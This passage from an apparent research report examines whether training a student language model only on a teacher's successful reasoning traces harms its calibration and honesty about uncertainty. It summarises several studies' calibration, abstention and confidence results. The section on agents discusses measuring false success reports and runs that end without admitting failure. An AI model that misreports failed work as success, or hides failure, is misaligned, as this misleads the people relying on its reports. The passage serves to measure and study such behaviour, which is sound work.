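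The developer should count confident assertions as well as expressions of doubt, because both can become less frequent. In the diagnosis study by Singh and colleagues, the student trained on cleaned traces expressed uncertainty about half as often as its teacher, but it also made fewer confident assertions (0.51 per response compared with 0.67), so its tone had become flatter rather than simply more certain. The developer should also do these counts separately for the final answer and the reasoning trace, since a user may see only the answer.

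Another measure is the abstention rate, the share of questions the student declines to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which abstention got worse by an average of 24% after reasoning fine-tuning, across 20 datasets and two pairs of models. The study did not isolate the effect of training only on successful outputs. A student that declines every question would score perfectly on questions with no answer, so the developer also has to report the abstention rate on questions the student can answer.

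For agents, the developer can check final reports against the logs of what the agent did. If the filtered student solves more of the easy tasks, the tasks it still fails will be harder, and its rate of false reports may change for that reason alone. Comparing reports only on tasks that all the students failed avoids this problem. The developer should also count runs that end with no report, or with a report that makes no claim, since these contain no false statement but don't admit failure either.

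### Measurements before and after filtered training

A search found no published study that trained matched students with and without a success filter and then compared their confidence. Some studies measured a model before and after filtered training, with mixed results.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking whether the student has become overconfident in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics traces from a larger DeepSeek model, keeping only traces with correct answers. They measured confidence by how concentrated the student's next-token probabilities were on a few tokens, without asking it for a number.

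When taken before the model began to reason, this measure became worse at predicting which problems the model would solve. Its AUROC, averaged over four tests, fell from 0.594 to 0.526, close to chance. Most of the fall came from the small AIME 2025 test. On MATH500, the largest test, the AUROC fell only from 0.613 to 0.580.

Confidence was still useful during reasoning. Correct traces had higher confidence than incorrect ones for most of their length, and stopping low-confidence traces early raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%.

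The researchers also used confidence to choose among finished traces. Before fine-tuning, the most common answer among all traces was right 46.2% of the time, and the most common answer among the most confident tenth was right 46.4% of the time. After fine-tuning, these figures were 59.8% and 54.4%, so keeping only the most confident traces lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the student's traces resemble the teacher's so closely that right and wrong ones end up with similar confidence. A student trained on unfiltered traces might show the same effect. These tests measured how well confidence ranks problems or traces, so they don't show whether the student became overconfident.

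Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found a clear improvement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, using the model's own correct traces for mathematics and trivia. For these tasks they then asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

For the multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was measured using the probabilities of the answer options. Across all seven tasks, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

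This is good evidence that imitating correct traces doesn't have to damage calibration, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. The training data also included exercises in judging whether answers were correct, which may have taught the model to recognize its errors. Reinforcement learning on the same data left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809, so the exercises alone do not guarantee an improvement. Xie and colleagues argue that fine-tuning produces calibrated probabilities because it trains the model to match how often each answer occurs in the data. This holds only if the data represent the real task, and filtering for success makes them unrepresentative by design.

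An experiment by Xi and colleagues approximates the missing control, a student trained on unfiltered outputs. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on traces from the released reasoning model, without selecting for correct answers or changing the stated confidence. On three datasets outside the training set, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.522, compared with 0.542 for the reasoning model. The student was nearly as overconfident as its teacher even though its training data included failures, so keeping failures does not prevent overconfidence when the teacher was confident in them too.

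Zhang and colleagues tested distillation from a copy of the model that had extra help, such as an expert's demonstration. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%, but its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between the two shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The gap shrank in all eight combinations of model, subject and training method that the paper reports, even though average confidence rose in every one. The researchers nevertheless state that this training made overconfidence worse.

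In some of these cases, confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On tasks that required software tools, the chance that a right answer from Qwen3-8B had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, probably because nearly all answers now had a confidence close to 1. With the same training method, this chance also fell for Olmo-3-7B on science questions, but it rose in the other two cases.

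Some of the finished models that studies have compared were trained partly on filtered successes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, and found that the reasoning models expressed their confidence more accurately. The setup was designed to rule out higher accuracy as the explanation. DeepSeek had trained one of the six, a Qwen model, mostly on filtered successes. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were better calibrated on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning on long traces, but cautions that such training may obscure signals that help predict failure. In both studies, learning to reason at length may have improved calibration more than any filtering harmed it.

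The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned two older models on the same examples of self-correction. Calibration improved in Llama-2-7B and got worse in a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The researchers suggest that the examples did not suit the second model's way of reasoning. The result of testing the filter on one model may therefore not hold for another.

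The missing comparison would take little extra work, because Li and colleagues already generated the incorrect traces they discarded. They could train one more copy of the same model on a random sample of all the traces, then ask every copy to state its confidence. This would show how much of the change came from the filter.
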